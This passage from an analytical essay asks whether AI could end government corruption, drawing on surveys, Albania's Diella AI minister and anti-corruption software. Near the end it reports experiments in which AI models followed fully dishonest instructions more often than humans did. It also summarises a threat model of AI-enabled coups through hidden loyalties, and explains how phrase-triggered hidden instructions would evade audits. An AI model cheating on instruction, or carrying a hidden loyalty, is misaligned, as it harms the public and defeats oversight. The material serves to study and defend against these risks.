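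The study also has an important limit as evidence about the hope of honest government, because Pickering and colleagues asked about AI working *for* the government. Someone who thinks all ministers are corrupt has good reason not to give them a powerful new tool, but might be delighted to see AI replace them. That person would appear in the survey results as an opponent of AI.

In two experiments and a follow-up study, Spatola and MacDorman (2021, *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders*) found that people more readily accepted artificial agents replacing politicians as decision-makers when they considered their leaders untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral. This is the best evidence that disappointment with politicians contributes to the hope placed in AI, and it fits the campaign in Tama, where Matsuda offered voters a robot in place of a human mayor.

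The two findings are compatible, because trust in government may make people willing to let officials use AI, while distrust makes them willing to do without officials. A politician who promises to "bring AI into government" could therefore appeal to either group, though the two would want quite different systems.

People can be open to replacing politicians with a machine without regarding its rule as legitimate. In Starke and Lünich's *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), different groups of participants read about European Union politicians making decisions alone, an algorithm making them alone, or an algorithm making suggestions that politicians then had to pass. The researchers expected participants to rate politicians working alone as the least able to achieve their goals. But according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants saw the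 algorithm acting alone as illegitimate and were more accepting when it supported human decision-makers.

The same review mentions a survey in which enthusiasm for AI decision-making was highest among business and government executives (47%) and lower among manufacturing and service workers (35%). Executives have the least reason to feel that institutions have failed them, and they are also more likely to imagine themselves instructing the AI.

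Distrust of government also doesn't seem to make a country as a whole more enthusiastic about AI. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) reports that Americans' trust in government information has fallen since 2024 on subjects from the economy to elections. Pew's surveys show that worry about AI rose slightly over much of the same period. This is weak evidence, because national trends can hide opposite changes in different groups, but it doesn't support the idea that people who lose trust in the federal government turn to AI instead.

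### Choosing an algorithm and disliking its decisions

Surveys ask people to imagine an AI in charge, but in the experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), choosing one gave it power over their pay. More than 200 people in Britain and Germany did a series of tasks for money and voted on whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the earnings between pairs of participants. Over 60% chose the algorithm, which was surprising because earlier research had mostly found that people prefer humans for decisions with a moral side.

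The experiment partly tested whether people chose the algorithm because they expected it to be impartial. Concern about biased decisions did not drive the choice, since most participants favoured the algorithm whether or not there was a risk of discrimination. At least in this setting, the result counts against the argument that people want AI in government because nobody can bribe it.

Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports that participants liked the algorithm less once it had decided, rating its decisions as less fair and less satisfying than those made by humans. The ratings depended mainly on how much money participants got and on their own ideas of fairness. They tolerated decisions that followed a different fairness principle from theirs, such as an equal split when they thought earnings should match effort, but reacted very badly to decisions that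 fitted no principle. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), where Chugunova works, concludes that an algorithm would have to apply fairness principles consistently to meet people's expectations.

So even if most people voted for an AI judge, they might not accept its judgments. The experiment involved small sums and two strangers, and nobody could appeal or vote the algorithm out. If a government took away someone's housing benefit on the advice of an AI, that person would find the decision much harder to accept.

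Thinking about AI may also make people more critical of human officials. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter led an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, including Hungary, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. His team asked participants how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with AI making the decision and once with human recruiters. The team randomized only the order of the two questions.

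Participants who thought about AI first were more worried about discrimination by humans than those who answered the human question first. People who thought about biased recruiters first were also less worried about AI. Stoeckel says in the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* that people pay closer attention to human shortcomings "once AI becomes part of the reference point" they have in mind.

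Some distrust of institutions may come from comparing them with AI, which makes it harder to say whether distrust causes hope for AI. A voter who has put up with a slow and unfair permit office for years may become angry about it only after hearing that a machine could do the job. The order of questions in a poll could also change its results. People who are asked about corrupt politicians first will probably give more favorable answers about AI.

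With 11,000 participants, the team could detect even a tiny shift, and the university's summary reports the direction of the effects but not their size. The experiment shows that the comparison influences people, but the effect may be small.

AI can damage confidence in institutions in other ways too. Researchers in Munich and Vienna analysed a survey of over 37,000 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were also less satisfied with how democracy works, according to LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*. Among these respondents, distrust of institutions went with fear of AI rather than hope for it.

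### When people feel they have no control

In psychology, compensatory control is the tendency of people who feel they lack control to rely on an outside source of order, such as God, government or scientific progress. The theory is based on the assumption that people find it hard to live in a world they regard as random. When they cannot manage events themselves, they take some comfort in thinking that something else can.

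Earlier researchers had found that people with little control believe more strongly in God. Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, at the University of Amsterdam, asked whether people who are not religious believe more strongly in human progress when they have little control. Their article *Yes we can* (2010) describes four experiments, and Rutjens's *Start making sense* (2012) covers them in more detail.

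In the first experiment, students wrote about a recent event that they either had or had not been able to control. Typical events they could not control were a computer failure or a missed train connection. They then read a short essay arguing that human progress is an illusion and rated its author on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who had recalled lacking control gave the author an average of 4.42, compared with 5.63 from the others. Only 36 students completed it.

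Feeling powerless made people defend progress in particular, and the effect wasn't just a bad mood that made them dislike all critics. To check this, the researchers gave half of a new group of 155 participants the same essay and the other half an equally negative one about the Dutch railways. This time they made some participants feel powerless by asking for three reasons why the future is uncontrollable. These participants again rated the critic of progress lower than the others did (4.06 compared with 5.01), but both groups gave the critic of the railways about the same score (4.61 and 4.71).

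In the third experiment, the researchers gave a questionnaire to 25 students on a European flight and 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control (3.96 out of 7, compared with 5.28 on campus). They also believed more in progress (an average of 4.13, compared with 3.41), which was measured by agreement with statements such as "In two decades, we will live in a better world than that of today". They were no more inclined to believe in a higher power, and none of the 43 students described themselves as religious.

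This is the weakest of the experiments. The researchers could not assign people to the flight at random, and students on their way somewhere may be more cheerful about the future than students on campus. Sitting in an aeroplane, an impressive product of technical progress, might also make people think well of that progress. The researchers argued that their statistics ruled this out, because the difference in belief was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for how much control people felt. But the difference shrank by only about a third, and with 43 people it could easily lose significance without disappearing.

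The last experiment used more direct measures with 94 students. Those who had thought about lacking control gave higher priority to funding stem-cell research and nanotechnology, and ranked hybrid and electric cars higher as a way to cut carbon emissions. A smaller group of 43 also drew lines on a graph to show how they expected the world to change by 2100. A line could rise by about 18 millimetres at most. For technology, the average rise was 17.8 millimetres among students who had thought about lacking control and 14.1 among the others. For morals and society, the averages were 6.8 and 1.1 millimetres.

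In these experiments, the lines for moral progress are the results most relevant to the hope for honest government. Students who felt in control expected almost no moral improvement in the rest of the century, while those who felt powerless expected a fair amount, although nothing in the experiment had given them a reason to. People who feel powerless might likewise welcome a claim that AI will soon end bribery.

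But Rutjens and his colleagues did not ask about AI, so applying their results to it is an analogy. A person can believe in progress and expect people to bring it about, through better schools or braver judges. The theory also allows people to lean on government as their source of order, and it does not predict that they will prefer AI unless government looks incapable of providing any. The participants were mostly young Dutch women at university, and experiments this small tend to produce exaggerated effects when they produce any. (Meijers and Rutjens later studied whether belief in progress makes people complacent.)

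Experiments that do involve machines suggest that AI can also cause people to feel they have lost control. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* describes three experiments, the first with 270 Chinese participants, on how people react to the threat of robots. The researchers concluded that this threat can lead people to prefer a stricter social hierarchy, in which everyone's role is clear. The effect was weaker when people thought that society could manage robots well. As the theory predicts, these participants were compensating for a loss of control, but they sought comfort in human hierarchy because the machines were the source of the threat.

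Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested what happens when the AI works well. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific and had each of them read short descriptions of three government services: tax administration, welfare benefits and the assessment of suspects for bail. In some descriptions, humans did the work. Others said that AI did routine parts of it and explained the benefits. A third set added a warning that the government might become dependent on the AI, that citizens might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

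Reading about useful AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also strengthened people's feeling that they were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5.

The warnings had larger effects. Any of the three raised the feeling of lost control to around 5.4, and trust in government fell below its level in the descriptions with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI, even though they had also read about the benefits.

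Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible pattern they call "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI because it works, more people then notice how much they depend on it, and they turn against it. Their participants read about invented services for only a minute or two, so the experiment cannot show how people would feel after years of getting their tax refunds on time, when they might no longer notice the AI. But the result is a problem for the hope that AI will relieve the public's sense of powerlessness. Someone who turns to AI because officials ignore them could find it faster and more honest but feel even less able to influence it.

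### Machines that remind people of gods

Some critics suspect that people use AI to fill the place of God. If so, we might expect people to think about the two in similar ways. Spatola and Urbanska (2020) tested this in two studies, reported in *God-like robots*. In the first, participants rated their positive and negative attitudes toward gods, robots, AI, humans and animals. Using a statistical method that groups similar patterns of ratings, the researchers found that AI, robots and gods formed one group, and humans and animals another.

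The second study tested associations that people might not be aware of. The researchers flashed a word and masked it so that participants would not consciously read it. The word was either a neutral control or a reference to a god, a machine, or a human or other animal. Participants then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real word. After a hidden word for a god or a machine, they recognised religious words faster than neutral ones, which suggests that the machine words had brought religious ideas to mind.

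These findings concern AI directly, but they show that people associate AI with gods, not that they have faith in it. Gods and superintelligent machines are both powerful, mostly invisible and often frightening, and films have presented robots as creators or destroyers for decades. A person could connect the two ideas for these reasons and still not trust an AI with even a small decision, such as where to eat. Spatola and Urbanska did not test whether the people who linked AI most closely with gods also hoped for the most from it.

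Karataş and Cutright (2023) looked at behaviour and reported that reminding people of God made them more willing to accept recommendations from an AI, because thinking about God made them feel small and more aware of human error. If correct, this is almost the reverse of what the idea of a substitute religion predicts, since it implies that belief in God and reliance on AI go together. Moore and colleagues (2024) challenged the finding, and it would be unwise to rely much on either version until other researchers settle the dispute.

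### Measuring corruption itself

Most of this research measures trust in government, fear of discrimination or disappointment with leaders, which are related to corruption but not quite the same. People may distrust an honest government because it is incompetent or because it is run by a party they oppose. They may think their government is corrupt and trust it anyway if it looks after their region or their relatives. Spatola and MacDorman came closest by asking about leaders whom people considered immoral, but a leader can be immoral without being corrupt.

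Researchers could directly test whether corruption drives people towards AI by asking them how corrupt they think their officials are and whether they would want an AI to replace those officials. None of the surveys and experiments described above reports that comparison, so the claim is still mostly a reasonable guess.

Even that test would be harder to interpret than it sounds. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played citizens or judges in a corrupt transaction, with incentives that depended on their choices. The researchers also asked them a general, survey-style question about corruption. Judges who accepted more bribes thought there was more corruption. The third who accepted the fewest gave an average rating of 2.61, and the third who accepted the most gave 2.88. The link between behaviour and perceived corruption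 was stronger for judges than for citizens.

The difference is modest, but it suggests that people call their society corrupt from different positions. Some have paid bribes and would like to stop, while others have taken bribes and see corruption everywhere partly because they take part in it. The paper recommends that surveys ask people which side of a corrupt transaction they have been on. This would be especially useful in polls about AI, because a clerk who lives on bribes may agree that the system is corrupt and still have a strong reason to oppose the use of AI that would prevent bribery in his office.

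## Whether AI removes corruption or moves it to those who run the system

Suppose the clerk loses the argument and the government installs an AI system to issue permits, so he can no longer sell them. People will still write the system's instructions, be able to change them, and decide which complaints get a second look. If those people are as willing to take bribes as he was, builders will bribe them instead.

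The usual way to think about this is the economist Robert Klitgaard's formula from *Controlling Corruption* (1988), that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. An official has a monopoly if people can't get a permit anywhere else, and discretion if the official is free to decide who gets one. Accountability is the chance that somebody will discover an improper decision and make the official answer for it. Nobody can measure the three in common units, so the formula works better as a checklist than as arithmetic, and it leaves out factors such as pay and conscience. It is useful here because AI can push the three terms in different directions.

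AI most obviously reduces the clerk's discretion, which is what people mean when they say nobody can bribe a machine, but some of that discretion passes to whoever operates the system. In a country with 400 permit offices, a builder who wanted to ignore the fire rules would have to find a corrupt clerk in every town where he worked. If one system decided for all 400 offices, he would need only one corrupt person who could alter its instructions. That person would have a monopoly over permits nationwide, so the favour would apply in every town.

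AI could increase accountability or reduce it. A system can record every application and every decision, so an honest auditor could check all 400 offices from one desk. But it could also refuse applications for reasons nobody can explain, and applicants who would have argued with a clerk might assume that the computer must be right.

### Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced on 11 September 2025 that software called Diella would be his minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella was to assess every bid independently. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes Rama as saying it would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". The German broadcaster DW quotes a further promise, that every public fund would be "100% transparent". Few politicians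 have stated a utopian hope so precisely. Rama also had an audience abroad, because Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure to deal with corruption first.

Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft and introduced it on 19 January 2025. Nicole Anliker of the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung writes that the first version answered questions and guided people through online forms. A few months later, the agency gave it a voice and the image of a woman in the traditional dress of northern Albania. Fortune (2025) reported that by September it had helped users with about 1 million digital inquiries and documents.

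This was a sensible use of a chatbot, and it may have prevented some petty bribery, since a person who gets a certificate online doesn't deal with a clerk who might ask for cash. But explaining a form, unlike choosing the winner of a road contract, involves no decision that anyone would pay to influence.

When Rama brought his programme to parliament the following week, opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Opposition members believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption but, according to Fortune, did not explain how.

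Three months later, on 16 December, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime (SPAK) announced that it was investigating the manipulation of tenders at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. Tirana Times reported that the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were under house arrest and that the authorities had declared two businessmen wanted.

The fullest account of the allegations comes from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarised its report in August. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that kidnappers threatened to kill a technology entrepreneur in 2025 to make him drop his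 appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

No court had established any of this by then. Prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had indicted nobody. A special court had ordered the seizure of property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash worth more than €40 million. The April order described in Alfa Press' *Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes* (2026) was based on "reasonable suspicion", a much lower standard than proof of guilt. Some reporting blurred the two, such as Tirana Times (2025), which wrote that the investigation had "revealed the existence" of a criminal group inside the agency's leadership, although prosecutors would still have to prove that.

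Ergys Agasi, one of the two wanted businessmen, was arrested in the port of Durrës on 26 August 2026 after months at large, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). In October Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office, where she has to report twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*.

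Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that prosecutors suspect the criteria in several high-value tenders favoured particular companies. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and nothing in the published allegations suggests that anyone tampered with it. But the allegations indirectly damage Rama's promise, because an AI that scored bids impartially against such criteria could still pick the favoured company every time. The contract would look cleaner than before because no human had chosen the winner. To prevent this kind of fraud, a system would have to judge whether the criteria made sense, and someone would have to act when it flagged a problem.

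The people who build such a system could also teach it to overlook certain evidence, or give it false data. A New York Times report, reposted by the Albanian site Alfa Press, raises this worry but also quotes a more hopeful expert, Dr Hoxhaj, who understood the scepticism but pointed out that the government had not interfered in the investigation and that the accused had been exposed. That counts in Albania's favour, though the credit belongs to prosecutors rather than the software.

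Thirty-nine deputies of Albania's opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that dealt with Diella, the virtual minister. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority.

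The opposition lost on grounds unflattering to the government. The court held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, as Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reports. It then found no ground on which it could review the decrees, because they set no general rule, the deputies were not a party to any conflict between branches of the state, and there was no actual official whose eligibility the judges could examine.

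The court's full reasoning, published on 9 November, describes Diella as an instrument for processing data in procurement. It has no legal capacity of its own and is neither a minister nor a ministry. The constitutional rules on who may hold office and what other interests officeholders may have therefore do not apply to it, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

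Diella is not a minister in law, so the humans around it remain legally responsible. This is better for accountability, because if it had that legal status, an official could blame it for a corrupt contract, and nobody can fine or imprison a program.

Rama has not given up the idea. In September 2026 he defended Diella before the United Nations General Assembly as a way to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November he told a forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. The same month, Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message. 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci* describes the model as a reform meant to increase transparency. In Klitgaard's terms, centralised purchasing leaves fewer officials with discretion but gives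 those who remain a larger monopoly.

Diella's role in procurement is still unclear. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but by August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Albania has therefore not yet tested whether an AI can award contracts honestly, though announcing one did not protect the government from scandal over procurement.

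### Software for people who are already looking

Elsewhere, governments and campaigners have used software mostly to help people find corruption, not to replace the officials who commit it. The best example is Brazil, where the federal audit court, the TCU, uses a program called Alice to read newly published tender notices and alert auditors to signs of trouble, such as requirements that shut out competitors. A related tool, Monica, gives auditors an overview of public purchases, and another, Sofia, points out relevant records while they write their reports. None of the three can cancel a contract, but they make it more likely that someone with the power to do so will see the relevant documents.

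Brazilian citizens have built such tools too. In 2016 a group of programmers and activists started Operação Serenata de Amor, which used a program named Rosie to look for odd expense claims by members of Congress, such as implausibly expensive meals. Early in 2017 the group reported to the lower house 629 suspicious claims by 216 of its deputies. The claims were not necessarily fraudulent, and the sums were small. But the group could start without a minister's permission because the expense data were public.

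Fernanda Odilla, a researcher who studies corruption, counted 31 such tools in Brazil for *Bots against Corruption* (2023), some made by civil servants and others by citizens. She found that the tools mostly search and cross-check large datasets, that few used AI to its full potential, and that outsiders had little opportunity to check how they worked. The last finding is a concern because the owner of a tool that nobody audits could set it to ignore corruption by friends.

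Nils Köbis, Christopher Starke and Iyad Rahwan think the crucial question is who uses the AI. In *The Promise and Perils of Using Artificial Intelligence to Fight Corruption* (2022), they distinguish top-down uses by governments from bottom-up uses by citizens, journalists and campaign groups. Governments have better data, including tax and bank records, and they can punish people. But they can also use an anti-corruption system to watch their opponents and protect their allies, so a top-down tool may strengthen the people it should restrain. Citizens who use AI to watch officials don't gain that kind of power, but they depend on the government to publish data and on courts or voters to care about the results.

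Ukraine shows how the two can work together. After the revolution of 2014, volunteers and officials built an electronic procurement system called ProZorro, which became compulsory for public buyers in 2016. Companies bid through competing private marketplaces connected to one central database. In a standard tender they lower their prices over several rounds, and afterwards anyone can read the bids. The software is open source. ProZorro therefore raises accountability and makes it easier for new suppliers to take part, which weakens the hold of favoured ones.

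Publishing government information achieves little if nobody reads it. Transparency International Ukraine therefore set up DOZORRO, a platform on which businesses and campaign groups report suspicious tenders, and in 2018 it added an AI model. The model learned from about 20 experts' assessments of some 3,500 tenders. The organisation says that, compared with the fixed warning signs used until then, the model found 26% more tenders with a poorly justified winner, 37% more with unjustified disqualifications and 298% more with signs of collusion between bidders.

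If the older method found very few cases of collusion, a fourfold increase may still be a small number. These were also suspicions for people to investigate, not proven offences. Still, the model was learning from experts outside the government, and a ministry that disliked its results could not simply turn it off.

A ministry could, however, make purchases that the software did not check. Wartime rules allowed Ukraine's defence ministry to sign contracts without publishing them on ProZorro, and in January 2023 the journalist Yuriy Nikolov revealed that it had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias each for eggs that cost about 7 in the shops. The ministry blamed a technical error, a deputy minister resigned, and parliament then required more disclosure of prices. There were good military reasons for some secrecy, but anyone who judged Ukrainian procurement by ProZorro's records alone would have missed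 the egg contract, much as the anti-corruption agency in the earlier example missed the bribes that nobody reported.

In China the officials under surveillance had more control over the software. Stephen Chen described a system called Zero Trust in the South China Morning Post in February 2019. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies, and it could draw on more than 150 protected government databases. It looked for signs of corruption, such as an unusual transfer of property or a contract that went to an official's relative, and it could check satellite images to see whether a road had been built after a village paid for it.

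Since 2012 the system had run in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, and had caught 8,721 officials in misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Several local governments, including Mayang county in Hunan province, then stopped using it.

Local authorities were able to remove Zero Trust, and Chen's article suggests that it was too effective for local officials' comfort, but there were other reasons to hesitate over using it. One official who still used the system said that it could quickly point to a corrupt colleague but was not very good at explaining why. Chen doesn't report how many people it wrongly suspected, so we can't calculate how often it was right. A party that can search every official's bank records and family ties also has a powerful means of enforcing loyalty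 as well as honesty.

None of these cases includes a measure of corruption itself in similar places with and without the software. The best comparison of that type concerns audits done by people. Brazil's federal government used to choose municipalities for audit by public lottery, which lets researchers compare those that had been audited before with those that had not. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, mainly because officials became more afraid of legal consequences. AI could make audits much cheaper and more frequent, and the effect might then be several times as large, but that would still be far from "100% free of corruption".

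### When people let a machine cheat for them

Operators may also behave worse because a machine carries out the act for them. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in Nature as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine report them and told it how to behave in one of three ways.

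| How participants had the rolls reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
| They chose the data from which the machine learned | about half |
| They set a goal for it, from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Someone who moves a dial towards profit can get false reports from the machine without writing a rule they would recognise as a lie, such as "when the die shows one, report six". Part of the last drop may come from the dial itself, because a scale from accuracy to profit encourages people to choose a compromise. That does not explain the fall from 95% to 75%, which happened with explicit rules.

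In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or an AI model such as GPT-4. They did not consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than the human agents did. Banning the specific act reduced the models' compliance more than a general reminder about ethics did, but usually did not eliminate it.

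These experiments involved small sums and no visible victims, and the models they tested are now old. Newer models might refuse more often, and Gray Swan's tests found that models differ enormously in how often they cheat. But the goal dial is uncomfortably close to how a minister would probably direct an AI system. He could tell it to give more weight to "local experience", knowing that this would favour his cousin's company, without having to ask for that outright.

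A corrupt minister today needs subordinates to carry out his wishes, and some of them refuse or go to the police. If an AI complies where a clerk would have refused, the government loses an informal safeguard. However, instructions to an AI can leave a written record, unlike a spoken hint to a subordinate, though the record helps only if the minister can't delete it.

### Kingmakers

Lechterman raises the same worry about Hidalgo's plan to give every citizen a software agent that negotiates laws. He argues that the experts who design the agents would hold the real power, because they would decide which questions the agents ask, how the agents fill in opinions their owners never expressed, and when the agents compromise. The only legitimate way to give anyone that much power would probably be a vote, and citizens would then be electing representatives again.

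The designers could change the result of a vote without falsifying anybody's opinion. Suppose that 60% of citizens have a view on a new mining law, and that 55% of them oppose it. The other 40% have never thought about it, so their agents guess. If the designers' method of guessing makes two-thirds of these agents vote yes, the law gets 27% of the total vote from citizens who support it and almost 27% from the guesses. It passes with nearly 54%, although most people with an opinion are against it. Lobbyists could then influence the result by winning over the few people who write the guessing method, instead of millions of agents.

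An AI that held office itself would raise a similar difficulty. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman points out that elected officials do much more than answer questions and vote. They bargain with colleagues, manage staff and sit on committees, and he could not conceive of a chatbot doing all that without human supervision. AI agents have improved a great deal since he wrote this, but as long as an artificial politician needs a supervisor, people who want favours could try to corrupt the supervisor. Lechterman also mentions hacking and human manipulation among the reasons to distrust an AI governor.

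Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, clerks to process arrests and engineers to keep the power on. When enough of them refuse, the ruler fails, as the leaders of the attempted Soviet coup did in August 1991 when elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a handful of people might seize or keep power with hardly any human cooperation.

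They describe three ways in which this could come about:

- A head of state or of a company could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally and not to the law.
- Somebody involved in building a system could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep even after the army or the civil service had adopted it.
- A small group could have sole access to the most capable AI, and use it to plan, persuade or hack far better than anyone who opposed them.

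The argument also applies to ordinary graft, which needs accomplices. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors allege a scheme that involved agency managers, businessmen, criminal intermediaries and people in law enforcement. Each extra participant in such a scheme may quarrel over money, boast or give evidence. A director who could steer contracts by altering one system would have fewer accomplices to pay or to fear as witnesses.

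All this depends on AI that can replace most of the people a ruler needs, including those who use force, and no government has such a system. But developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and a machine that always refused them would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. The Nature experiments are a reason not to take such refusal for granted. Whether a system refuses will depend on a small number of developers and their customers. An article in Tech Policy Press objects to this concentration of control, saying that a few people at even fewer companies are choosing whether to build artificial general intelligence at all, which it calls self-evidently undemocratic.

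### Audits, open code and divided control

Defenders of AI in government can reply that this problem is not unique to AI. Every state already gives dangerous powers to some officials, such as those who count votes or print money, and manages the danger by having other people check them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend such safeguards, including audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems.

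Auditing is the most practical of these for a permit office or a procurement agency. Auditors can submit batches of near-identical test applications, which works well for detecting a crude bias that affects every application from one region. This method is unlikely to detect a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a bid contains a particular phrase, because the auditor would have to guess the phrase. To find such an instruction, auditors would need the system's training data, a record of every change to its instructions, and permission to test it.

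Open code helps most when the system follows rules that people can read, as ProZorro does. But a modern AI model's behaviour comes mainly from billions of numbers set during training, and publishing them would not let a citizen see why a company lost a bid. A government using such a model would do better to publish the criteria, the bids and the reasons for each award, so that losing companies could challenge them. Those companies know the business and have a strong motive to check the reasons.

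Divided control means no single person has the power to do all of the following: build the system, change its instructions, judge complaints and dismiss the auditor. Suppose a corrupt change needs the consent of three people, each with a one-in-ten chance of accepting a bribe. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three accept is one in a thousand, but if the same politician appoints all three, it could be close to one in ten. Using AI models from several companies to judge each bid would help in a similar way, provided no one person wrote the instructions for all of them.

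These safeguards can work, but they depend on people who can defy the government, and such people are scarcest where corruption is worst. Albania has some, including the prosecutors who investigated the director of AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, but the prosecutors do not.

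## Whether more intelligence would bring cures and a fair share of wealth

Bribery survives partly because some people live on the proceeds. Hardly anyone has a similar stake in Alzheimer's disease, so efforts to cure it should meet less resistance. The hope for cures depends more than the hope of ending corruption on a premise that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman share, which is that people go without things mainly because intelligence is scarce.

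Whether more intelligence would help meet a need depends partly on whether anybody already knows how to meet it. Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's, and more intelligent machines would clearly help with that. It is harder to see how they would help with tuberculosis, which doctors have known how to cure for about 70 years, or with hunger, since farmers already grow enough food for everyone alive.

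Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments*, which describes the company's work with charities and health ministries, makes a similar distinction. The company writes that scientists already understand many neglected diseases well enough to develop drugs or tests, but funders are guided largely by the size of the market. Alzheimer's, mental illness and various cancers still need basic research. The point about funding deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic sells AI and has a commercial reason to blame a shortage of intelligence instead.

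### Where the years go

A new drug usually starts with a target, often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Researchers design a molecule that acts on it, test the molecule in cells and animals, and then begin three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the American drug regulator's description of these phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients and can last two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, so roughly one in 16 passes all three.

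Suppose that a drug takes 12 years, three for discovery and nine for trials and approval:

| | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.3 years | 9 years | 9.3 years |
| Instant discovery | 0 years | 9 years | 9 years |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.3 years | 4.5 years | 4.8 years |

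Making discovery ten times faster shortens the total time by less than a quarter, and making it instant would save only about four months more. Halving the length of the trials saves another four and a half years.

The clinical stage has recently been getting longer. It took a median of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, compared with 14.9 the year before, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Biology does not dictate all of this, since a company could plan its next trial before the last one ends. (The first article's author works for IQVIA, which sells help with exactly that.)

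The table shows the wait for a single drug, not how many drugs arrive. If AI also produced ten times as many good candidates, ten times as many could finish their trials 9.3 years later. Amodei's compressed century is mainly a claim about how many drugs arrive. But every candidate needs volunteers, and ten times as many trials would compete for mostly the same patients.

### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

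As of 18 November 2026, according to the tracker, the US regulator, the FDA, had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The best test of what AI can contribute is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico used AI to find both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a drug candidate took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

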